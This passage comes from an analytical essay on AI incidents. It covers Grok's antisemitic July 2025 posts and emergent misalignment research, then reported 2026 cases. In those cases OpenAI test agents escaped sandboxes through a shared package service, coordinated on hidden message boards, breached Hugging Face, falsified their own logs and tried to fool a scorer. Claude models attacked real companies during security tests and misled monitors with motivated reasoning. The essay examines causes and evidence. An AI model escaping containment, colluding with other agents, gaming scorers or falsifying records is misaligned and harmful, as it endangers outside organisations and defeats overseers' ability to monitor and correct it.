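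xAI's ablations can't settle this. Suppose the company gave Grok the same threads with and without the three lines and found that the Nazi posts disappeared without them. That would show the lines were necessary in that setup. To show that the model was blameless, it would also have to give the same lines to a different model, or to the version of Grok from before July 4, and get the same posts. In the published account, xAI mentions "multiple ablations and experiments" but gives no rates and no comparison between models.

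xAI had presumably used the old instructions before retiring them. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* shows that one of them, the "extremely skeptical" line, was in the prompt published in May. If Grok had once run with the whole set and not praised Hitler, something else must have changed by July. xAI didn't say when it last used the instructions, so nobody outside the company can check.

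One possible explanation is the rest of the prompt. The X user Wyatt Walls observed that the weekend's edits had also removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about X posts and search results. Without that warning, a bot told to mirror a thread might do much more damage. The "politically incorrect" line was also in the prompt, and it resembles the first of the three lines that xAI blamed. In its account, xAI treats the old wording as an accident and doesn't mention the new wording, which it had approved at most two days earlier.

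Mowshowitz was "very confident" that adding the "politically incorrect" line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have produced anything like Grok's posts. Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, also doubted that one line was enough. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, he said that using only a system prompt to keep Grok from Nazi rhetoric would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape," and that a shift in training was the more likely explanation.

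Both men commented before xAI revealed the other instructions, and neither had run a test. Messing's argument also assumes that xAI had built its safeguards sensibly. The company's first statement said it was now banning hate speech before Grok posts, but did not make clear whether it had a working filter earlier.

The New York Times ran the closest thing to an outside experiment, putting Grok's past published prompts back into the API and asking 41 political questions under each. One question, cited in The Decoder's summary, was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to say without neutral statistics under the May prompt, but under the July 6 prompt it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By July 11, xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, though Grok still leaned left on social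 questions such as abortion.

This shows that the published prompts could shift Grok's politics quickly and without retraining. It doesn't test what caused the Hitler posts, because the summary describes a survey of political opinions, without hostile threads or the restored instructions.

Nobody appears to have published a test of those instructions, either on another company's model or through Grok's API. A researcher could easily run one by giving several models the restored lines and the Steinberg thread, asking each the question about historical figures a few hundred times, and counting the answers that praised Hitler. If only Grok gave such answers, its weights would be part of the cause. If most models did, xAI's explanation would look much stronger. Meanwhile, people have tended to accept that explanation as fact. 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, a later video about the incident, lists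 the restored text among its resources as the instruction set "that caused the MechaHitler episode".

Musk's first explanation, that Grok was too compliant, is about as convincing as similar claims about other chatbots. Users did bait Grok, as they had baited Microsoft's chatbot Tay into praising Hitler in 2016. Messing thought Musk's explanation was partly true but didn't account for all the posts. It also doesn't explain why Grok was so much more compliant on July 8 than in June.

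### X posts, retraining and an early Grok 4

Several outside experts blamed Grok's use of X posts. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that Grok was partly trained on them and that they are often full of conspiracy theories. Messing said looser moderation could make such data more hateful over time, but that nobody could tell without seeing the data.

Training on X posts plausibly made the behavior possible, since Grok had to learn the phrase "every damn time" somewhere and X is an obvious source. It does not explain the timing, as Engadget pointed out, because training data changes gradually, while Grok's behavior changed in days. Grok also reads X while it answers, which would be a configuration cause. A bot that finds a hateful post and treats it as reliable can repeat it without having trained on it.

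The theory that xAI had retrained Grok to be less "woke" fits the dates better. Musk had announced such a plan in June, and his July 4 message is at least consistent with a new version of the model. A former xAI employee told the Financial Times that staff were trying "to force Grok toward a particular view without sufficient safety testing" (reprinted in The Irish Times as *How Elon Musk's rogue Grok chatbot became a cautionary AI tale*, 2025). The employee didn't say whether staff were doing this by training or by prompting. In the same article, James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, called Grok "badly tuned", but "tuned" is as ambiguous here as when Google used it about Gemini.

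Only about two weeks before July 4, Musk described a plan to use a new model to rewrite all human knowledge and then train another model on the result. The full plan was probably not finished by that date, but a smaller round of fine-tuning would have been feasible.

The Times's experiment is some evidence that xAI did not thoroughly retrain Grok to change its political slant. It included a version of Grok sold to businesses, which runs without xAI's editorial instructions and gave fairly neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. If xAI had trained a strong right-wing slant into the weights, this version's answers should have shown it. But the Times tested the model later, and xAI could have changed the weights in between.

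Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told the Associated Press that the update was likely a "soft launch" of Grok 4. If so, X users had been talking to a new model that was not ready since the weekend, which would explain why the change began before the new prompt. Ringer also said that fixing the problem would probably require retraining, and that filters and prompt changes would only be "Band-Aids".

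Most of the available evidence is against Ringer's theory. CBS News' *Musk unveils Grok 4 update* and Czopek both say that Grok 3 made the posts, although neither explains how they knew. Grok was also back on X within a few days, by the time xAI apologized, and the posts did not immediately resume. A few days is too short for much retraining. However, a filter could have hidden a faulty model, so the theory is unlikely but not refuted.

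### Emergent misalignment

Some observers thought of a recent experiment in which a model started praising Nazis after training that had nothing to do with them. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. The examples contained no politics or hate speech.

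The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions, such as which historical figures it would invite to dinner. About 20% of its answers to the eight questions chosen for the main test were misaligned, as were about 6% of its answers to a wider set. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. Tufekci, in *'Garbage in, garbage out' behind AI's Nazi meltdown*, wrote that the model praised Hitler, vowed to enslave humanity and tried to trick users into harming themselves.

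Two comparisons suggest why this happened. A version trained on secure code stayed normal, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the change. A version trained on the same insecure code also stayed normal if the user in each example had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The change apparently came from what the examples implied about the assistant: by learning to harm users secretly in one task, the model learned to act like a malicious character in others.

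If xAI fine-tuned Grok to be provocative or "politically incorrect", the model could have learned a broader lesson about what kind of character it was supposed to be. An American Prospect article (2025), excerpted by jmason in *How Did Elon Musk Turn Grok Into MechaHitler?*, made a version of this argument. It argued that models learn to be kind, truthful and unprejudiced together, so training them to be "anti-woke" also activates racism, cruelty and Nazism. The article goes too far in saying that fine-tuning can't separate these associations. Betley and colleagues' experiment with examples framed as being for a computer security class shows that changing the examples can greatly change what a model generalizes.

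The experiment shows that narrow fine-tuning can cause broad hostility, but not that it did so in Grok, which the researchers did not test. Nobody outside xAI knows whether the July 4 improvement involved fine-tuning. If it did, the training examples might themselves have been antisemitic, and Grok would have learned what it was taught, with no surprising generalization. Arthur B., whom Mowshowitz quoted, joked that xAI must have trained Grok on insecure code, then guessed that the company had tried to extract an ideology from the X users Musk follows.

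Private Grok's apparently normal behavior also counts against this explanation, since a malicious character in the weights should have turned up there too, but it doesn't rule it out. Dubiński and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model can seem almost normal until a harmless instruction brings out its misaligned answers. xAI's restored instructions could have done something similar to a model that looked fine without them. xAI's ablations would then have come out exactly as the company described, even with the cause partly in the weights.

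Outsiders could have looked for such a tendency that week by asking Grok the same open-ended questions through the API, first with no system prompt and then with the restored lines. This test is much harder to run now because that version of the model may no longer be available.

### Grok 4's surname and Musk's opinions

Within days of its launch, Grok 4 was sometimes answering "MechaHitler" when users asked for its surname, and sometimes searching for Musk's opinion before giving its own on a disputed subject. Unlike the July 8 posts, these searches were visible in the reasoning Grok 4 displayed, and AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed them with the question "Should we colonize Mars?"

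xAI explained both in mid-July, in a statement quoted by Willison. Grok 4 has no surname, so it searched the internet for one and found the viral jokes about MechaHitler. As for opinions, the model reasoned that an AI doesn't have any but that it was made by xAI, so it looked up what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company.

The first explanation is convincing. The jokes were widespread that week, and a model that treats search results as facts about itself would easily repeat them. xAI confirmed that reports of Grok's misbehavior were feeding back into its answers, which outsiders could only suspect in Bing Chat's case. The explanation also means that Grok 4 could call itself MechaHitler without having written any of the earlier posts, so the name doesn't support Ringer's theory. A simple way to check the explanation would be to turn off the search tool and ask for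 the surname again, but xAI didn't report doing so.

Grok's habit of consulting Musk's views is harder to explain by configuration alone. The Decoder (2025) found that Grok 4 had no official instruction to follow them. The search tool let Grok look them up, but the tendency to do so came from the model, which had somehow learned to substitute its owner's opinions for its own. xAI acknowledged this when it wrote that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

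xAI changed the prompt first. It added an instruction for Grok 4 to base its responses on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". It also added a line instructing Grok 4 not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching in such cases. xAI later added "even when asked" to that line, presumably because users could still get Grok 4 to look itself up by asking.

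## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, July 2026

In July 2026, a year after Grok's offensive posts, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI first described the break-in mainly as the work of very capable models fixated on a test. Five weeks later, it also blamed its own training, security and response to earlier warnings.

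### Out of the sandbox

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each task names a program and one weakness in it, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without direct internet access and intended each agent to work alone. But the agents could install software through a shared package service, which had internet access.

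From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Some soon found they could leave messages for each other in the package service, and flaws in the service gave them a way onto the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They examined the agents' behavior at OpenAI's request, on terms they agreed with the company. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

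Between July 11 and 13, the agents used credentials that people had accidentally exposed online, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run commands on 41 of its servers and download four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing which model was behind it, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking on its data. It linked the intrusion to its models on July 20, after an alert about suspicious activity in its own network.

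### July 21 and August 26

OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on July 21. It wrote that the models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to that test. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. It described the test environment as highly isolated and said that the models had escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the package service. It mainly concluded that safety and security must keep pace with capabilities.

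That was accurate but incomplete, and people in the industry wanted to know more. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI promised a technical report, while its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions. OpenAI published the report on August 26, together with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| | July 21 | August 26 |
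|---|---|---|
| Why the agents attacked | To get test solutions | To get test solutions, though most already had the flag and doubted that it was enough |
| Setup | Reduced safeguards and an unknown flaw | The same, plus no monitoring of the agents' reasoning during the test |
| Training | No explanation | Rewarded cheating, persistence and unapproved communication |
| Earlier warnings | No mention | Signs in late May, alerts on June 27 and July 5 |

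OpenAI also changed its description of the research model. On July 21 it called the model a "pre-release model", but a week later it clarified that the model was a prototype never intended for the public.

### The package service and the missing safeguards

There is strong evidence that the package service was a cause. When one agent tried to reach the internet directly on July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked it, and the agent got out through the package service instead. The agents also noticed each other there, because the service did not keep their activity separate. Giving each agent its own copy of the service, with no internet access, would probably have prevented both problems.

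OpenAI had already tried a narrower repair. Agents in an earlier round of testing had gained administrator access to the package service, and on July 4 they used the service so heavily that it stopped working. Over the next two days, staff fixed the flaw the agents had used, removed a shared credential and rebuilt the service, which also erased the agents' messages. Testing resumed on July 7. By the end of July 8, agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board.

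After the first flaw was repaired, the agents looked for another, so their readiness to look was part of the cause, along with the flaw itself. But the repair was not a clean test of whether configuration caused the behavior, because OpenAI left the service shared and connected to the internet.

The effect of the reduced safeguards is harder to assess. The agents ran without OpenAI's usual filters, system prompts and automatic review of risky actions. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models attacked surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate "can drop over 100x" with the harness and system prompt it uses in its products. Most of the earlier incidents had no such comparison between setups.

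However, OpenAI gave no underlying rates and didn't say which model it had tested. It had shut down the research model by late July, so the test may have used a different one. A prompt can also hide a tendency that remains in the weights. Even a hundredfold reduction might not have been enough, because it would turn 700 attackers into 7, and it took only one agent to find the Hugging Face credentials and share them with the others.

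The missed warnings explain why the activity continued, though not why it began. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and accessing the internet. On June 27, after an alert, responders traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym agents using the package service as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI wrote that the leaders handling the July 5 alert did not know about the board or understand its importance. It also wrote in the technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the summary that they "should have".

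OpenAI also has a tool that monitors a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the version it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI had already revised its monitoring knowing what had happened.

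### What training had rewarded

OpenAI's explanation of the training causes begins with reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test setup, copied the original and received a high reward, which made similar cheating more likely. In another case, an agent had to set a particular time for a post on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to do this. The agent took control of the underlying machine to change the time, and training rewarded that too.

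OpenAI then used AI to search the chains of thought from past training. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment they were not supposed to touch. The overall rate of unapproved communication stayed roughly flat, but the rate of more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

These trends would be expected if training caused the behavior, but they are weaker evidence than OpenAI's audit of the reward behind the goblins. This time, OpenAI reported individual examples of rewarded cheating and a rising rate, but did not say whether cheating usually scored better than honest attempts at the same task. A model might also probe more as it becomes more capable, because it has learned how. The evidence comes from OpenAI alone, since the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover training.

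OpenAI trained the research model to keep working for a long time and to collaborate with other agents through an official tool. OpenAI believes the model generalized from this training and began to collaborate through improvised channels as well. That hypothesis is reasonable, though OpenAI could have tested it by training a version without the collaboration exercises.

Training and configuration partly overlap as explanations for this incident. OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when agents could already use the package service to communicate and reach the internet. The configuration mistake therefore gave the model a chance to learn the behavior. Rebuilding the service erased the messages but not what the model had learned, which may be why a new message board appeared so quickly.

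Models other than the research model also misbehaved. Some GPT-5.6 Sol agents took part in the attack. On July 19, agents running on another internal model used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access to the package service. The models may have learned similar habits in training, or they may have behaved alike because they were in the same badly secured environment.

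### Tasks that nobody could solve

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

To see how large that difference is, suppose the agents discussed 100 different tasks.

| | Tasks in the test | Tasks discussed | Share discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved | 198 | 93 | 47% |
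| Solved at least once | 700 | 7 | 1% |

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other, whatever the total.

This is good evidence that hopeless tasks triggered the behavior, and the histories of individual agents support that conclusion. The agent that started the main board in July had concluded that its task was impossible, and it asked for ideas in its first message. The first known message on the earlier board came on May 12 from an agent in training that needed a file it couldn't get.

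The figure doesn't show how the trigger worked. An agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, while an agent with an impossible task keeps going and has more time to find the board. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join. It could have separated the effect of an impossible task from the effect of extra time by comparing agents that had used the same amount of reasoning on solved and unsolved tasks.

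An impossible task was also far from enough to make an agent use the board. If OpenAI had launched just 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the test, about 4,400 would have had unsolved tasks, several times the number that used the board. A model that had learned to report a broken task and stop would not have needed the board. OpenAI now plans to reward that behavior in training, which suggests that it sees the impossible tasks as a trigger and the model's persistence as the deeper problem.

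(Unsolved does not necessarily mean impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the intended weakness, which is more than the 22% that OpenAI's models had never solved. A model can sometimes get the flag another way.)

### Fooling the scorer

OpenAI said in July that the agents wanted the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of them attacked Hugging Face mainly "to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it", as METR and Redwood told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness.

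The investigators had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked, and found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives often overlapped. Still, OpenAI's original explanation seems to fit only a minority of the agents.

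OpenAI's August summary comes closer to this view. It acknowledges that most of the agents already had the flag, but still describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. The technical report mostly keeps to the earlier explanation.

The agents were trying to fool a scorer that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so they could have submitted it and received full marks. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had been instructed to use only the intended weakness and told that any other approach would fail. That warning is a possible configuration cause, since without it some agents might have submitted their flags and stopped. Forlini noted that OpenAI has not published the prompt, so outsiders can't judge how strongly the warning was worded.

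The agents did not mistake the attack for part of the test. Wijk and colleagues searched only 10 to 30 transcripts on this point, but they often found agents recognizing that their own actions, or those of other agents, were unintended. They found none that decided the attack was allowed. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

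A few agents refused to take part. Others objected to particular tactics, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would be social engineering. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began took part in it. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

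Many of the agents also aimed to falsify the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found that this had happened in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The falsifications were small experiments directed at the scorer the agents imagined, and there was little sign of agents trying to deceive people. OpenAI wrote that no such attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts unless the monitors use different records from those the investigators received.

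### An engineering failure or a more serious misalignment

Some people see the incident mainly as a failure of security engineering. Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm* treats it as a lesson for companies about the risks of testing models. A blog post, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, separates what the models did from what the system around them permitted, under the heading "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI". On this view, the break-in happened because OpenAI gave a hacking test to models that were good at hacking, with weak containment and very large budgets.

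OpenAI's technical report partly supports this reading. It describes reward hacking as a long-standing problem in all leading models. It describes the incident as misaligned behavior in an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents all at once.

But "outlier" is a poor description, because this kept happening. Agents set up a message board and reached the internet in May, took over the package service in June and did much the same again in July. OpenAI wrote that it is difficult to ensure every training task can be solved as intended, so its models will keep running into impossible ones. Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during security tests.

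In the summary published the same day, OpenAI took a graver view, calling the incident a "warning shot" and writing that today's models could escape human control. It also paused some of its training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). It used the time partly to improve security, so the pause doesn't prove that OpenAI blamed the training.

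Wijk and colleagues' findings are the best evidence for the more serious reading. Ordinary reward hacking should raise an agent's own score, but some of these agents risked failing their tasks to run experiments that could help only other agents. One agent hesitated to give up a large remaining budget, but agreed after others urged it to go ahead. OpenAI also found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were seeking access and credentials for the group.

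A less alarming explanation is that many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they believed the scorer would fail them anyway. OpenAI had also trained its models to work with other agents, so they may have treated messages from strangers as instructions from teammates. That would still be misalignment, because the agents put requests from other agents above limits that many of them understood. A better sandbox would have contained this tendency but not removed it.

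OpenAI ran several models on the same test. Reporting what share of each model's agents joined the attack could show how much of the tendency was specific to the research model. The 95% figure doesn't show this, because OpenAI hasn't said how many agents it launched with each model.

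## Claude's break-ins during security tests, 2026

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations, and it judged these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Six weeks later, after finding a fourth incident, it called the models' behavior misaligned. Anthropic also explained what was wrong with its first account, whereas OpenAI had only added causes to its own.

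### Four incidents

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find a hidden piece of data by breaking into a fictional company's computers. Irregular, an outside firm, built the test environments. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

Claude Opus 4.7 made no progress against its assigned target and then found a real company with nearly the same name. It attacked that company in four runs, and in the worst one it downloaded user records and deleted an account.

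Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model that Anthropic offers to selected partners, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into a security company's database.

An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut down automatically after 24 hours. It searched the internet for the target and broke into an unrelated company's system, but stopped when it identified the company as real.

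The fourth incident dates from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally cut off its own target and tried to end the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. The model eventually broke into a third party's machine. Anthropic missed this case in July because its first search, which relied on AI agents, overlooked some records. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other incident as serious.

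### The argument from a false belief

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave the first explanation. A capture-the-flag exercise instructs a model to attack something. The models had good reason to think that everything they could reach was part of the exercise, since Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access. Realistic details didn't show that the systems were real, because such exercises often include them. In their chains of thought, the models mostly wrote that the systems they found were simulated, a conclusion Anthropic called "arguably" reasonable.

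On this account the cause was configuration. The models attacked real companies because someone had given them false information about where they were.

Anthropic also saw a hopeful pattern across the three models in the July report. The oldest, Opus 4.7, kept attacking after recognizing that its target was real, while the newest, the research model, stopped on its own. The company cautioned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

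The July post already contained evidence against its own argument. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year. It needed an email address to publish the package, and it tried to get money for a phone number so that it could register one. Anthropic acknowledged that this fell short of "ideal behavior" whatever the model believed. The argument also did not fit Opus 4.7 very well, because that model had written that its target was real.

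### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, still blamed operational security but added two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company said it didn't yet know whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that they were on the real internet.

In its September 9 assessment, Anthropic gave the two problems more weight and called them biased reasoning and recklessness. It wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only evidence was what Claude had said. It attributed the mistake to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly. Anthropic had published the July post six days after staff found the first three cases.

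Mythos 5's repeated statements that nothing was real misled one of Anthropic's automatic monitors, much as they had misled the people who wrote the July post. When staff ran the monitor on the record of the model's attack, it flagged only about 1% of its actions. When they removed the chain of thought and left only the actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### What Mythos 5 could recognize

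Researchers first tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognized that it was dealing with a real system. They showed fresh copies of the model the outputs that its tools had returned during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly done so for only three outputs, or about 1%. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the other 27% were real or simulated.

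Copies of Mythos 5 with the same weights could recognize most of the clues, which is good evidence against a capability limit but weaker evidence of bias. The researchers asked the copies whether each output looked real, whereas nobody had asked Mythos 5 during the incident. The copies also weren't given Anthropic's false statement that there was no internet access. A sensible person told this by the organizers would also have read the clues differently. Anthropic didn't report a test in which the copies saw the original prompt along with each output, which would have separated the effect of the false statement from the effect of the model's own earlier reasoning.

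Other results are harder to explain by the prompt alone, because the prompt stayed the same throughout the run. At many points in the record of the run, the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it said they might in up to 88% of its answers. By about its 250th action, this had fallen to 15%, and it was near zero when the package went online, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown.

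Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when the researchers described its answer as a private note (27% of the time) than in ordinary answers (13%). When it admitted some risk, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of those cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1 or 2% when challenged, though it had received no new information.

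### Changing the record and running it again

These answers all come from the model, whose writing had already misled Anthropic. Resampling relies less on the model's honesty. Researchers cut the record of an incident at a chosen point, change one thing in it, and let the model continue from there many times. If the model then acts differently, what they changed probably matters. For longer continuations, another Claude model simulates the outside systems' responses, so no real systems are at risk.

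The main results for Mythos 5 were as follows.

| What the researchers added | What happened |
|---|---|
| Signs that the systems were real, such as genuine certificates | Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but acted outside its sandbox about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
| A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | It never continued with the original plan, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish the package |
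| A reminder of which systems were in scope, placed last | It stopped in 90% of reruns |
| The same reminder, placed three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% of reruns |

The first row is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it thought the internet was simulated, it should have attacked less often when made to doubt this. In one rerun, it described the site as the real index "or a very complete simulation" and went ahead anyway.

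The second row shows that the supposed simulation still mattered. One explanation for both results is that Mythos 5 would continue as long as it could find even a slight possibility that the systems were fake. Only a statement that ruled this out stopped the original plan.

The reminder was an instruction to deal only with the systems named in the task, and Mythos 5 never stopped without it. When the model took one turn of its own after the reminder, the share of reruns that stopped fell from 90% to 55%, and with two turns it fell to 45%. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two models it studied closely. A sentence in the prompt can therefore prevent an attack, but it may lose much of its effect early in a run of nearly 2,000 actions.

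Resampling has limits, several of which Anthropic states. An edited record may look artificial to the model. Each rerun also includes everything the model did before the cut, so one that starts mid-attack can show what keeps the attack going but not why it began. Anthropic used AI graders to classify most of the results and couldn't check them all by hand, so it trusts differences between conditions more than individual percentages.

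Anthropic also used interpretability tools, which try to read information from a model's activations. One tool turns activations into short written descriptions. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 of its actions, and for 44 of them (19%) the descriptions indicated that the environment was real. A second tool found traces of words such as "probably" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% of positions in comparable text.

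These results might mean that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down. But the first tool sometimes produces false output, and the difference found by the second is small. For 4% of the model's answers to follow-up questions, the descriptions also mentioned rationalizing, but Anthropic points out that a text arguing for a convenient conclusion could be described that way even if the model had no hidden doubt. The company calls the interpretability evidence inconclusive by itself. It found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, so biased reasoning is much better supported than deliberate lying.

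### Three models that went wrong differently

Anthropic studied three of the four models in depth. All three cases had the open connection and the false statement about it in common, but different things stopped the models.

| | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it wrote about its targets | Simulated | Part of a sealed copy of the internet, until it recognized a real company | Real, but included in the exercise |
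| Effect of signs that the target was real | No clear effect on its actions | Sometimes stopped | No effect |
| What reliably stopped the attack | A plain statement that the host was real | Inserting into its reasoning that the target was real | A note prohibiting access |

The research model used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet was real and reached the wrong answer, as it did in 75% of reruns. It treated 31% of the evidence from this period as signs of a real system, compared with 66% for a fresh copy. When researchers asked about this, it always acknowledged at least some bias.

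In July, Anthropic took the research model's decision to stop as a good sign. But when the researchers reran the record from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If the chance were the same and independent for every ten actions, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances were independent. Either way, the original decision is weak evidence of whether newer models behave better.

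The issue with Opus 4.7 was whether it had permission to access the company's system. When the researchers asked, it said in 89% of its answers that the company was real and in 75% that it was authorized to access the system. When they asked who had authorized it, it always admitted that its actions weren't permitted. In reruns, it engaged with the company's site 69% of the time. Adding a registration record that showed the business was long established left this rate at 67%. A notice on the site prohibiting access reduced it to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a firmer note from the user reduced it to zero.

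The researchers also gave other models Mythos 5's record up to the point where it had committed to its plan. This changed the weights but kept the setup the same, a comparison missing from most of the earlier incidents. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 declined to take the next step every time, Opus 4.8 declined about 80% of the time, and Mythos 5 declined about 23% of the time.

That points to a cause in Mythos 5's weights, though the method exaggerates the difference between models. Anthropic chose moments at which the original model had gone ahead, so that model was likely to do badly on its own record. Opus 4.7 also did worst on its own record. New simulated exercises avoid this problem because they started from the beginning. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of them, compared with 12% to 39% for seven other Claude models. The absolute rates are less meaningful than the differences between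 models, because the AI that ran the exercises was trying to bring out bad behavior.

The July post presented Opus 4.7 as the worst case because it was the model that knowingly attacked a real company. By September, Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5. Mythos 5's statements about a simulation had counted in its favor in July, but they became the main evidence against it after Anthropic tested them.

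### The case for an operational failure

The operational explanation is still partly right. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. This is very plausible because the Claude models used a connection that was already open, whereas OpenAI's agents had to exploit a flaw to get out.

The setup had other faults besides the open connection. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope, and Irregular had given a fictional company the name of a real one. Two of the models strayed only after they had lost their assigned targets, and one of them had tried eight times to quit.

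Some of the resampling results also support this explanation. When the researchers gave the research model a working command for abandoning a broken task and told it there would be no penalty, it quit every time within four turns of losing its target. This suggests that the model was not determined to attack anyone.

Anthropic now advises testers to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies when the environment is set up wrongly, whereas a false claim leaves the model to work out what else might be false.

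Some press coverage gave only the operational explanation. The Next Web, in its article on the September assessment, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, wrote that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out" and quoted Anthropic on the misconfiguration. That accurately describes how the models reached the internet but omits what Anthropic had concluded about their behavior once online.

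The fact that isolation would have protected outsiders is also weak evidence about the cause, because it would have done so whether the model was well-behaved or malicious. The July explanation more specifically attributed the models' attacks on real systems to false information about the internet. An incident in Britain provides a rough check on that claim.

### The UK incident, where the internet was open on purpose

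The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. In late July 2026, it ran one security challenge 122 times with seven models, giving them internet access so they could download tools. On July 28, its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

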